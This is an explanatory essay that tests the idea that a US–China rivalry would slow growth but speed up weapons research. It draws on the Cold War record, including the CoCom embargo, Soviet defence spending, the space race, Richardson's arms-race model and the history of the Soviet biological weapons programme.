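# The US–China arms race, economic growth and state-funded dangerous technology

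## The claim that rivalry slows growth and speeds up dangerous technology

The United States and China have the two largest military budgets in the world, and they trade heavily with each other. A long rivalry between them could therefore change both how fast their economies grow and how fast their governments develop new weapons. These effects may work against each other, because a smaller economy can fund less research overall, but a frightened government may decide to spend much more on weapons research.

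In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, asked whether slower growth might be good news because it would leave more time to work out how to make advanced AI safe. (FAI stands for "friendly AI".) The highest-scored reply came from Kawoomba, a pseudonymous commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, who said roughly that it depends on why growth is slow, because the pace of technology is what matters and economic growth only loosely tracks it. Research and development is so small a part of world output, Kawoomba argued, that "any old effect can dominate it". Kawoomba's example was a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow growth but strongly speed up research on dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses.

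Yudkowsky agreed in one line that research is small enough for other effects to outweigh it, but did not discuss the cold war example, which was only an illustration. Kawoomba gave no figures, assumed that governments outspend companies on research, and concluded that it was "anyone's guess" whether a slowdown makes states invest more or less. Another commenter noted that nobody can change a whole economy's growth while holding everything else equal. That is a good reason to examine the example closely, because a slowdown that starts with a banking crisis and one that starts with a cold war could have opposite effects on weapons research.

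### Four links

The claim needs four things to be true:

1. Rivalry cuts trade between the two countries.
2. Less trade lowers economic growth.
3. Rivalry raises what governments spend on weapons research.
4. The extra weapons research outweighs the loss from having a smaller economy to pay for it.

Trade-linked growth is the part of economic growth that depends on exchanging goods, capital and ideas with other countries. A country that loses a cheap supplier faces a one-time rise in costs, but losing contact with foreign engineers, customers and competitors can slow its learning for years. The two losses may therefore differ a lot in size.

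Rivalry can also slow growth without reducing trade. Military programmes use money, engineers and materials that private firms might otherwise have used. Economists call this crowding out. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) describes the most wasteful version, in which two states spend vast sums trying to get ahead of each other, end up with the same military balance, and are both worse off at home. So Kawoomba's claim that rivalry slows growth could be right for a reason unrelated to tariffs.

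### Arms races and the security dilemma

Here, an arms race means two or more states building up weapons or military technology in response to each other. A build-up for other reasons is not an arms race. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) pointed to the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with what any other power was building. Governments also buy weapons to help an industry or reduce unemployment.

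States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants a fight. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. Germany then built its own fleet, which the British saw as directed against them.

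Some scholars define an arms race more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10% a year after inflation, against a historical norm of 4 to 5%. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), whose figures are the most widely used, Chinese military spending rose 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025 and American spending rose 11%. That is about 5.5% a year for China and a little over 1% for the United States, so by Wallace's test the two countries are not in an arms race.

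That result matters less for Kawoomba's claim than it might seem, because states can race without raising total military spending. Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states pile up more of the same weapons, from qualitative races, in which they replace old weapons with new kinds. He argued that in a qualitative race governments mostly move money from old weapons to new ones, so total spending need not rise. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden warships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, between 1903–04 and 1908–09, when Britain introduced the Dreadnought battleship. Huntington also cited the initial drop in American military budgets as nuclear weapons spread through the armed forces from 1953 to 1956, but that example is weaker because the Korean War had also just ended.

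If Huntington is right, total military spending is a poor guide to whether rivalry speeds up weapons research, because research could grow quickly while the total stays flat. His argument also weakens the case that arms races slow growth, since a government that pays for new weapons by scrapping old ones takes little extra from the civilian economy.

The label "arms race" is disputed for AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) criticizes the military framing for hiding AI's potential to drive economic growth. This is a problem for Kawoomba. If rivalry speeds up research that also has civilian uses, some of that research will later contribute to growth, so "slower growth, faster dual-use technology" seems unlikely to hold over a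 long enough period.

### What happens if the research share doubles

The claim that extra weapons research can outweigh a smaller economy rests mostly on arithmetic. An economy that produces 100 units of output and grows at 3% a year will produce 134.4 after ten years. If a cold war cuts growth to 2.5% a year, the economy will produce 128.0, about 5% less.

Suppose also that the government raises weapons research from 0.3% of output to 0.6%. (These shares are invented, to show how the sum works.) The research budget W is the share s multiplied by output Y, so the budget changes by the factor

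(new s ÷ old s) × (new Y ÷ old Y) = 2 × 0.952 ≈ 1.9.

In the tenth year, the government spends 0.77 units on weapons research, about 90% more than the 0.40 it would have spent, despite the slower growth.

The result is so lopsided because the starting share is tiny. Raising it from 0.3% to just 0.315% would exactly make up for the lost growth. Doubling the share would be cancelled out only if the economy ended the decade at half the size it would otherwise have reached, which means shrinking by almost 4% a year. A growth gap of half a percentage point would take about 142 years to cancel out the doubling. Kawoomba's intuition was right as far as budgets go.

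If the share doubles in the first year, the country spends about 3.3 extra units on weapons research over the decade and loses about 32 units of output, nearly ten times the extra spending.

But the sum doesn't show that the share would double, and the available figures give some reason to doubt it. The military burden is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). SIPRI puts the American burden at 3.1% in 2025, down from 3.4% in 2016, and estimates China's at 1.7% in both years. China's large build-up therefore came from a growing economy rather than a growing share of it. Had China grown more slowly with the same burden, it would have spent less on its military, which is the opposite of what Kawoomba's example needs. These figures cover all military spending, though, and the share of it going to research may have risen.

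The sum also measures spending rather than results. A government that doubles its research budget does not get twice as many physicists or chip designers that year, and part of the new money goes on paying the existing ones more. If the cost of doing research rose by half, the 90% increase in spending would buy only about 27% more research. Parts can be scarce too, especially when the rival used to sell them. Western sanctions have forced Russia to buy dual-use components from or through countries that did not join the sanctions, and SIPRI reports that rearranging these supply chains has raised Russia's procurement costs overall. Russia is fighting a major war under very broad sanctions, so its troubles only hint at what could happen to China or the United States.

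Secrecy also wastes money. Huntington observed that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. Two rivals who each double their research in secret will pay twice for many of the same discoveries, so the world's knowledge of how to build weapons should grow more slowly than their combined budgets.

### The order in which technologies arrive

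Whether faster military research is bad depends on what it produces. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and they are hard to monitor. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

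Jonas Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a proposal for governing innovation. In the published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they added safer substitutes to the technologies worth speeding up, in the way that low-emission technologies can replace dirtier ones. They also said the approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They concluded that both are sometimes possible.

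Kawoomba's scenario looks like differential development in the wrong order, with general progress, including medicine, slowing while military research speeds up. The outcome could be less bad than that, because armies also fund vaccines and sensors. Bostrom regarded advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them, since its lead over potential enemies is then an advantage. That exception is little help in an arms race, because each government will believe that it is the responsible one.

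Slower progress across the board is not obviously safer either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out a simple model in which large organisations get new capabilities first and small ones catch up T years later. If science advances at rate g, the large organisations' lead is a factor of (1 + g) to the power T, so faster science gives defenders a bigger margin over small groups with bad intentions. With a ten-year lag, cutting g from 3% to 2.5% shrinks the lead from 1.34 to 1.28. The model is a reasonable way to think about terrorists, but it is little help in understanding an arms race between superpowers, because it counts only the small organisations' offensive capabilities, and in a US–China race the large organisations are building the weapons.

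### What would count as evidence

A fall in US–China trade just after a tariff or an export ban would support the claim that rivalry cuts trade, if trade with other countries did not fall in the same way. Evidence that the goods were travelling through a third country instead, as Russia's imported components do, would count against the claim, or at least suggest a smaller cost.

Showing that the lost trade lowered growth is harder, because slow growth may instead cause rivalry. A Wilson Center analysis holds that economic insecurity is driving China's belligerence. If so, slow growth and rivalry would occur together even if rivalry did no economic harm. Jervis gives a reason to expect the opposite, because the security dilemma operates less strongly when pressing needs at home mean a state must give up more to buy weapons. Comparing growth rates between tense decades and calm ones cannot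 separate these possibilities. Comparing industries that relied on the rival's market with industries that did not, before and after a particular measure took effect, comes much closer. It would also matter whether growth recovered. An economy whose annual growth drops from 3% to 2.5% for ten years and then recovers stays about 5% smaller than it would have been, but the gap stops widening.

For weapons research, the claim has to be tested against research budgets, separate from spending on salaries, fuel and ammunition. American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because of a sharp drop in military aid to other countries, according to SIPRI. The United States kept investing in nuclear and advanced conventional weapons, partly to deter China, so anyone looking only at the total would have wrongly concluded that the country was disarming. The reason for a budget increase also matters.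 An increase would support the claim if planning documents cited the rival's programme as a reason for it, but not if it mainly served to keep a shipyard open.

Testing the last link requires evidence of when weapons were developed more than how much governments spent. If a weapon worked years earlier than it would have without the rivalry, the extra spending outweighed the smaller economy in Kawoomba's sense. If a government doubled its budget but the weapon failed, or its scientists would have built it at the same time anyway, the claim fails in that case.

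## The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union

The Cold War is the closest precedent for Kawoomba's example. For about forty years the United States and the Soviet Union led rival alliances, restricted trade with each other's side and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. It is an imperfect guide to a rivalry with China, because the two superpowers bought little from each other to begin with. Trade was also a smaller share of world output, at 24% during the Cold War compared with 60% now, according to the International Monetary Fund speech *Cold War II?* (2023).

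### The embargo and the lost trade

In 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep the Soviet Union from getting strategic goods. It started work in Paris in 1950 and came to include almost all of NATO plus Japan. Export controls are legal limits on selling named goods, software or know-how abroad. They work badly when only one country applies them, since an American ban on selling a machine tool achieves little if a West German firm can sell a similar one.

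CoCom's members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. A government could ask for an exception, but any other member could veto it. CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to punish violations. The Battle Act of 1951 gave the United States some leverage by allowing it to stop aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Eastern bloc. West European governments had more trade with the bloc to lose, so they kept pushing for shorter lists and won large cuts in 1954 and 1958. Some firms broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg.

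The IMF estimates that trade between the opposing blocs fell from around 10–15% of world trade to less than 5%. Campos, Heid and Timini (2024), in *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation*, tried to separate the Iron Curtain's effect from other possible causes of this fall. They used a gravity model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with distance and other barriers. They filled gaps in the data using old East German and Soviet statistical yearbooks, and measured how much less countries on opposite sides traded than the model would otherwise predict.

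They expressed the shortfall as the tariff that would have had the same effect:

tariff equivalent = 100 × [exp(−θ ÷ 5.03) − 1]

Here θ is the estimated effect of the Iron Curtain on trade, and 5.03 is a standard value for how strongly trade responds to its cost. The tariff equivalent peaked at 48% in 1951, which gives θ ≈ −1.97. Since exp(−1.97) is about 0.14, two countries on opposite sides traded about a seventh as much as they otherwise would have, before any knock-on changes elsewhere. For comparison, earlier research implies a tariff equivalent of about 40% between countries at war with each other.

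The barrier eased from the late 1950s and settled at around 25% in the 1970s and 1980s. During the détente of the 1970s, neutral countries such as Austria and Finland could re-export Western goods to the East fairly easily, until the United States pressed them to tighten their controls in the early 1980s. Campos and colleagues estimated that, including knock-on changes, East–West trade would have been five times higher without the barrier at the start of the Cold War and about twice as high by the end.

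So the first link holds, although CoCom was only part of the reason. The estimate covers every obstacle to trade between the blocs. Eastern governments planned their foreign trade centrally, often by barter, and their currencies couldn't buy Western goods. They might have traded little with the West even if the two sides had been on good terms.

The second link looks much weaker. In the median Eastern country, consumption per person was nearly 1% lower in each year than it would have been without the barrier. Western losses were well below 1%, except in Iceland. These losses are in the level of consumption, not its growth rate. If the Eastern gap had opened gradually over forty years, it would have lowered annual growth by about 0.025 percentage points. The imagined cold war lowered growth from 3% to 2.5%, a reduction twenty times as large.

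The East's true loss could have been larger. The model takes each country's technology in each year as given, so it leaves out knowledge diffusion, the spread of productive ideas between firms and countries. Isolation may have done most of its harm by slowing that spread. The Western countries in the study are all European, so it gives no figure for the United States, but American trade with the Soviet bloc was so small that the US loss was presumably tiny. Campos and colleagues suggest that the East's growing losses may have pushed Soviet leaders towards market reforms in the 1980s, which is possible, though a 1% loss seems a small reason for so large a change.

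### Why the West kept growing

Between 1950 and 1973 the American economy grew by roughly 4% a year and Western Europe's by nearly 5%. Much of the European growth came from rebuilding after the war and from catching up with American methods. But the rivalry also encouraged trade within the Western bloc, which Kawoomba's example leaves out.

The political scientist Joanne Gowa argued that governments should open their markets to allies more readily than to rivals. Trade makes both partners richer, and a richer state can afford a stronger military. An enemy may spend some of its gains from trade on weapons, whereas an ally's extra strength helps to defend both countries. Gowa called these effects security externalities. Governments have reason to take them into account, but private traders do not.

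American policy fits this well. The United States helped pay for European reconstruction through the Marshall Plan and backed the European common market, even though the market's shared tariff put American exporters at a disadvantage. In 1955 it sponsored Japan's entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade despite the reluctance of several European governments. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the Soviet Union, since American exporters wanted open markets anyway.

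Gowa also expected allies to trade more freely when two great powers dominate the world, because an ally then has few other alliances to join and is unlikely to take its new wealth to the other side. Gowa's tests, on eighty years of data starting in 1905, supported both ideas. But Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, noted that past studies gave inconsistent results on how alliances affect trade.

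Campos and colleagues found in European data that trade barriers fell within both blocs before 1989, by about three times as much in the East as in the West. After the communist governments collapsed, trade among the Eastern countries quickly became harder than trade among the Western ones, so politics had probably been sustaining much of the Eastern trade.

The United States may have less to gain from such trade today. The IMF points out that non-aligned countries now have a larger share of world output and trade, and that political swings within countries make their future allegiance less certain. Gowa's reasoning implies that a government has less reason to open its markets to allies it may not have in ten years.

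### The Soviet military burden

Soviet economic growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 2% in the early 1980s, according to American estimates. The CIA found that industrial growth had already dropped from 8.6% a year in 1956–59 to 6.7% in 1960–63. Many people have blamed the arms race for the slowdown.

To test that, one would need to know what the Soviet Union spent on its military, and hardly anyone did. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote that only two or three people had access to the data. In *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, the economic historian Harrison (2003) collected rival estimates for 1980, which differ by a factor of six:

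| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of gross national product |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, 1989 definition | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| William Lee, former CIA employee (high) | 106 | 17.1% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (high) | 107 | 17.3% |

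Soviet officials deliberately understated the military budget by moving weapons purchases and military research into the budget for the civilian economy, which left mostly the running costs of the armed forces. CIA analysts ignored the budget and counted tanks, missiles and troops, then multiplied each quantity by an estimated price. Lee and other critics complained that this missed improvements in quality. Lee instead took the output of the machine-building industry, subtracted everything that went to civilian users and treated the rest as weapons. His method is prone to error because a small percentage error in either of two large numbers can cause a large percentage error in the difference between them.

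Subsidized prices also made Soviet defence spending hard to measure. The state subsidized the arms industry so heavily that, by one account, a defence rouble bought three or four times as much machinery as a civilian rouble. Harrison describes a document, apparently from a Soviet commission, that puts defence spending in 1980 at 165.56 billion roubles, or about 27% of national product. He was unsure whether it was genuine, because many of its entries are suspiciously round percentages of the total and nothing else corroborates it.

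Even the 7.9% figure is about two and a half times the American military burden in 2025 and more than four times SIPRI's estimate of China's. The Soviet case therefore shows how a much heavier military burden can affect an economy that is far less flexible.

But a heavy defence burden does not have to mean slow growth. If a government pays for weapons by holding down consumption, people are permanently poorer, but the economy can grow as fast as before. If it cuts investment instead, growth slows for some years while the stock of machines and buildings adjusts, and then recovers. Soviet investment held steady at 27–29% of output from about 1960, a very high share by international standards, so military spending probably came more from household consumption than from investment. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* warned that its own rouble estimates were "a very uncertain measure of burden",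 partly because the burden depends on what else the country could have done with the resources.

*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995), the best-known attempt to explain the slowdown, gives defence a small part. It found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. It also found some evidence that defence spending had "modestly contributed" to the slowdown, though a 1994 draft called that evidence tentative. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, reads Easterly and Fischer as denying that military spending could plausibly explain such an extreme record, which is compatible with a modest contribution.

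Easterly and Fischer's main explanation was that Soviet planners kept adding machines while the workforce barely grew, in an economy where machines were poor substitutes for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when extra machines are of little use without extra workers. In the standard model, the output from one more machine, relative to that from one more worker, is proportional to machines per worker raised to the power −1/σ. *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017), a set of slides on the dispute, gives Easterly and Fischer's estimate of σ as 0.37. At that value, doubling the machines per worker divides the relative output of an extra machine by about 6.5.

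Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found a mistake in Easterly and Fischer's equation. They had meant to let the pace of technical progress differ between decades, but the equation instead made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade. Saul reports that correcting this raises the estimated elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to 0.75. At that elasticity, doubling the machines per worker reduces the output added by one more machine, relative to one more worker, by a factor of only 2.5. In the corrected estimates, technical progress slows from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s, and the margins of error are much wider. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said that a modified model still gave a low elasticity.

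If Easterly and Fischer are right, turning tank factories into tractor factories would have added little growth, because the Soviet Union already had more machines than it could use well. If the main problem was slowing technical progress, the military could be more to blame, since it took many of the best scientists and engineers. None of these studies measures how much that affected growth.

In some accounts, the arms race caused the Soviet collapse as well as the slowdown. In one model that Harrison discusses, American military spending determines the minimum the Soviet Union must spend to deter an attack, and the government must also maintain a minimum level of investment and consumption. If the American economy grows faster, these requirements eventually exceed what the Soviet economy can produce. Harrison objects that the economy began to collapse only in 1990, after Gorbachev had decided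 in the late 1980s that a smaller force would be enough.

Slow growth did not restrain Soviet military spending. In *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) asked why the military budget had risen steadily for two decades as the economy slowed. Kawoomba had left open how a slowdown would affect such spending, and in the Soviet Union the military took a larger share of what growth there was.

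### Warheads and research budgets

Both countries' nuclear arsenals grew much faster than their economies. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950, about 18,600 in 1960 and 31,255 at its peak in 1967. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By the usual estimates, it had about 1,600 warheads in 1960 and 12,000 in 1970, overtook the United States in the late 1970s and reached about 40,000 in 1986. It added most of them while its economic growth was slowing.

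Warhead numbers measure production more than research. The timing of the hydrogen bomb is better evidence that rivalry sped up the science. In October 1949 the US government's senior scientific advisers on atomic energy recommended against a crash programme to build one. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test, and the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. Without the Soviet test, the advisers would have had a better chance of delaying the hydrogen bomb. The atomic bomb doesn't support Kawoomba's argument, because the United States built it during the Second World War, at first out of fear of Germany.

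According to the National Science Foundation, the federal government funded a little over half of all research and development in the United States in 1953 and about 67% in 1964, the highest share on record. Total research spending also grew faster than the economy, so federal research spending rose from about 0.7% of GDP to about 1.9%. Most of that money went to defence, space and atomic energy. The invented example in which a government doubles its weapons research share is therefore plausible.

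The surge had faded by the late 1970s, when federal research spending was down to a little over 1% of GDP, although the Cold War lasted another decade. The American experience is also a poor test of whether more research can outweigh slower growth, because the economy was growing quickly when research spending jumped as a share of GDP.

### What the space race did for local growth

The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 led the United States to create NASA in 1958. Three years later, President Kennedy promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from 0.9% of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, and its contractor workforce grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. This expansion makes the space program a good case for testing whether research done for a rivalry spills over into the rest of the economy.

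Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied American manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. NASA chose firms that were already promising, so the researchers could not simply compare places that got NASA money with places that didn't. Instead, as the working-paper version explains (Kantor and Whalley 2023), they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify what a country needed to get into space, regardless of NASA's preferences. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to find the counties and industries that had the right skills before the money arrived. Finally, they compared the growth of those industries with that of others, before and after the space race began.

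The favoured industries expanded by 35 to 50% in employment, capital and value added, but Kantor and Whalley detected no gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. The growing firms had not become clearly more productive even by 1992. Each dollar NASA spent added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares that with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending. The 30-cent figure deserves some caution because the working paper had put it at 1.60 dollars, but Kantor and Whalley found no local technological spillovers in either version.

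In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor explained the result by saying that the programme "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and sped up their development. This is close to what Kawoomba had in mind, a government racing ahead in one technology while the wider economy gains little. There is also some sign of crowding out, because inventors in space industries moved towards the places NASA was funding.

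However, the method could miss large benefits, because comparing counties cannot detect an improvement that reaches every county at once. In the early 1960s the Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes bought most of the integrated circuits made in the United States. This helped chip makers cut their costs, and factories everywhere could later use cheaper chips. Kantor and Whalley say their estimates are probably a lower bound on spillovers, since they exclude universities, NASA's own laboratories, other countries and everything outside manufacturing. They also cite research by Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, which found that the science cities the Soviet government built for space and military work are more productive and innovative today.

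### Richardson's model of an arms race

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race is older than the Cold War. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, developed it after serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the amounts of arms that two states hold, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states add arms. The terms ky and lx represent fear, since each state arms faster when its rival has more. The terms ax and by represent restraint, because the cost of arms slows a state's buildup more as its own stock grows. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would make a state arm even if its rival had no arms.

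Arms stop growing when both right-hand sides equal zero. For two identical states, that happens at x = y = g ÷ (a − k). If a, b, g and h all equal 1, the stable level is 2 when k and l are 0.5, and 10 when they are 0.9. An 80 percent increase in each state's fear therefore makes the stable level five times higher. If k and l are 1 or more, arms grow without limit because restraint is never enough to stop the growth. For states that differ, arms reach a stable level only if ab is greater than kl.

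The model can combine Kawoomba's two effects. Suppose a slowdown makes arms harder to afford and raises a and b from 1 to 1.1. If k and l stay at 0.5, the stable level drops from 2 to about 1.7. But if the rivalry that caused the slowdown also raises k and l to 0.9, the level rises to 5. A slowdown limits an arms race most when the race is already intense. If k and l are 0.9 throughout, the same rise in a and b cuts the stable level from 10 to 5.

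Richardson found that the equations closely fitted military budgets in the years before the First World War, but he had only a handful of data points. The equations fit the Cold War less well. Between 1967 and 1986 the American warhead stockpile fell by about a quarter while the Soviet stockpile more than quadrupled. The equations cannot easily produce that result with fixed values of k, a and g, and if the values can be changed whenever they don't fit the data, the model explains very little. Becker doubted that the Soviet build-up was mainly a response to outside threats, and pointed instead to the leadership's priorities and a system of decision-making that kept them in place. The Soviet biological weapons programme is even harder to describe as a reaction to the rival's arms, because it expanded after the United States had given up its own programme.

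Governments also react to what they believe their rival has. Around 1960, many American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles ready to fire. In the equation for American arms, y should therefore be an estimate of Soviet arms, which can be badly wrong. The equations also don't account for leaders thinking ahead, signing a treaty or deciding that they have enough. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

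The most serious gap for Kawoomba's claim is that x and y measure only the amount of arms, so a hundred more bombers and the first hydrogen bomb can count as the same increase. The model can describe how many weapons two rivals build, but it has no term for research and cannot predict how much sooner a new kind of weapon will arrive.

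## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike the microchips and rockets that governments paid for during the Cold War, biological weapons have no civilian customers, although much of the science behind them is also useful in medicine. Even armies have reason to avoid them, because they are slow and hard to predict, as Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American arms control group, points out in *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Private groups occasionally try to make them, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did without success in the early 1990s, but only a state would fund tens of thousands of people to work on them for decades. The Soviet Union did, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls its programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. No company would have done this work if the government hadn't, so the programme is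 a good test of Kawoomba's claim about weapons research.

### The treaty and the decision to break it

The programme began before the Cold War. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates it to 1928, when Germany was not yet an enemy and, by his account, no other country had one. The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol that year, but the programme was still legal because the protocol prohibited only the use of such weapons (NTI, *Russia Biological Overview*).

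The United States had its own programme until November 1969, when President Nixon ended all offensive work and kept only defensive research. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links the decision to growing pressure over American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Officials also reasoned that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would do more for poor countries than for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

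Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft in July 1969, a few months before Nixon's announcement. The draft banned research as well as weapons and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators later removed both provisions. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The two superpowers signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

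At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency the government set up in April 1974 and presented as a civilian organisation. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg works, Biopreparat ran a secret project called Ferment, which applied the new methods of genetic engineering to weapons.

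Biopreparat worked alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across the four organisations. The sites included at least seven or eight plants that the government kept on standby for use if a major war with the United States seemed likely. The network grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s, while the Soviet economy was slowing.

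### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the admission

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city in 1992. Using notes that local pathologists had hidden, the team identified 77 victims, of whom 66 had died. Most had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory. The death toll may be higher because many records are missing. The programme continued after the accident, and the government moved some of the work to Kazakhstan.

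Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the programme had continued until March of that year. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, also acknowledged that the military had caused the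 outbreak there. Russia agreed that September to let foreign experts into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled, and the talks ended in 1996 without the experts gaining access.

### How many people and how much money

Estimates of Biopreparat's staff usually range from 30,000 to 40,000. A review quoted by the bookseller Abbey's says that the whole programme employed as many as 65,000 people from 1928 to 1992, but doesn't make clear whether that was the peak or the cumulative total. All these figures also depend on whether they include guards, builders and workers at plants that mostly made ordinary products.

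Defectors supplied many of the early figures, but departments kept their work secret from one another, so even senior managers knew only part of the programme. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote its fullest history in 2012, also used interviews with other scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified British and American files. Alibek had described plans to put biological weapons on long-range missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union possessed such a weapon.

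Budget figures for the programme are not very reliable, because the money passed through several ministries and Soviet officials routinely hid military research in civilian accounts. The staff estimates give a rough idea of the cost. The Soviet Union had about 130 million workers in the 1980s, so 65,000 people would have been 0.05% of them. If each job, including laboratories and equipment, cost four times what an average worker produced, the programme took about 0.2% of national output. The multiple of four is a guess, but even doubling it would raise the programme's share to only 0.4%, whereas most of the estimates Harrison collected put total Soviet military spending at between 8% and 17% of output.

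### Why the programme expanded

Many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. Alibek later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured former weapons sites in the United States in December 1991.

American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that offensive work was secretly continuing. The White House's National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

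The deception's effect is uncertain. According to Bangor Daily News (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that it may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since false reports could have enlarged one branch of a programme that the leadership wanted anyway. The Central Committee papers do not mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, but this doesn't seem to have changed anyone's mind.

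The treaty also made cheating easy. It provided for no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could sign it, gain whatever reassurance came from the American promise, and continue its own work with little risk of exposure. Because the treaty did not ban research, a laboratory could describe almost anything short of a finished weapon as defensive work.

Secrecy also protected the programme from people inside the government. Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about it. Ministers who had to fund housing or food didn't know about the programme, so they could hardly argue against it.

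The institutes had their own reasons to want more work. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. One of the scientists, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became the Academy's youngest-ever vice-president, helped persuade the leadership that the new genetics had military uses. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics was official doctrine until the mid-1960s. Military money offered biologists a way to catch up, and it might have attracted them even if relations with the United States had been good.

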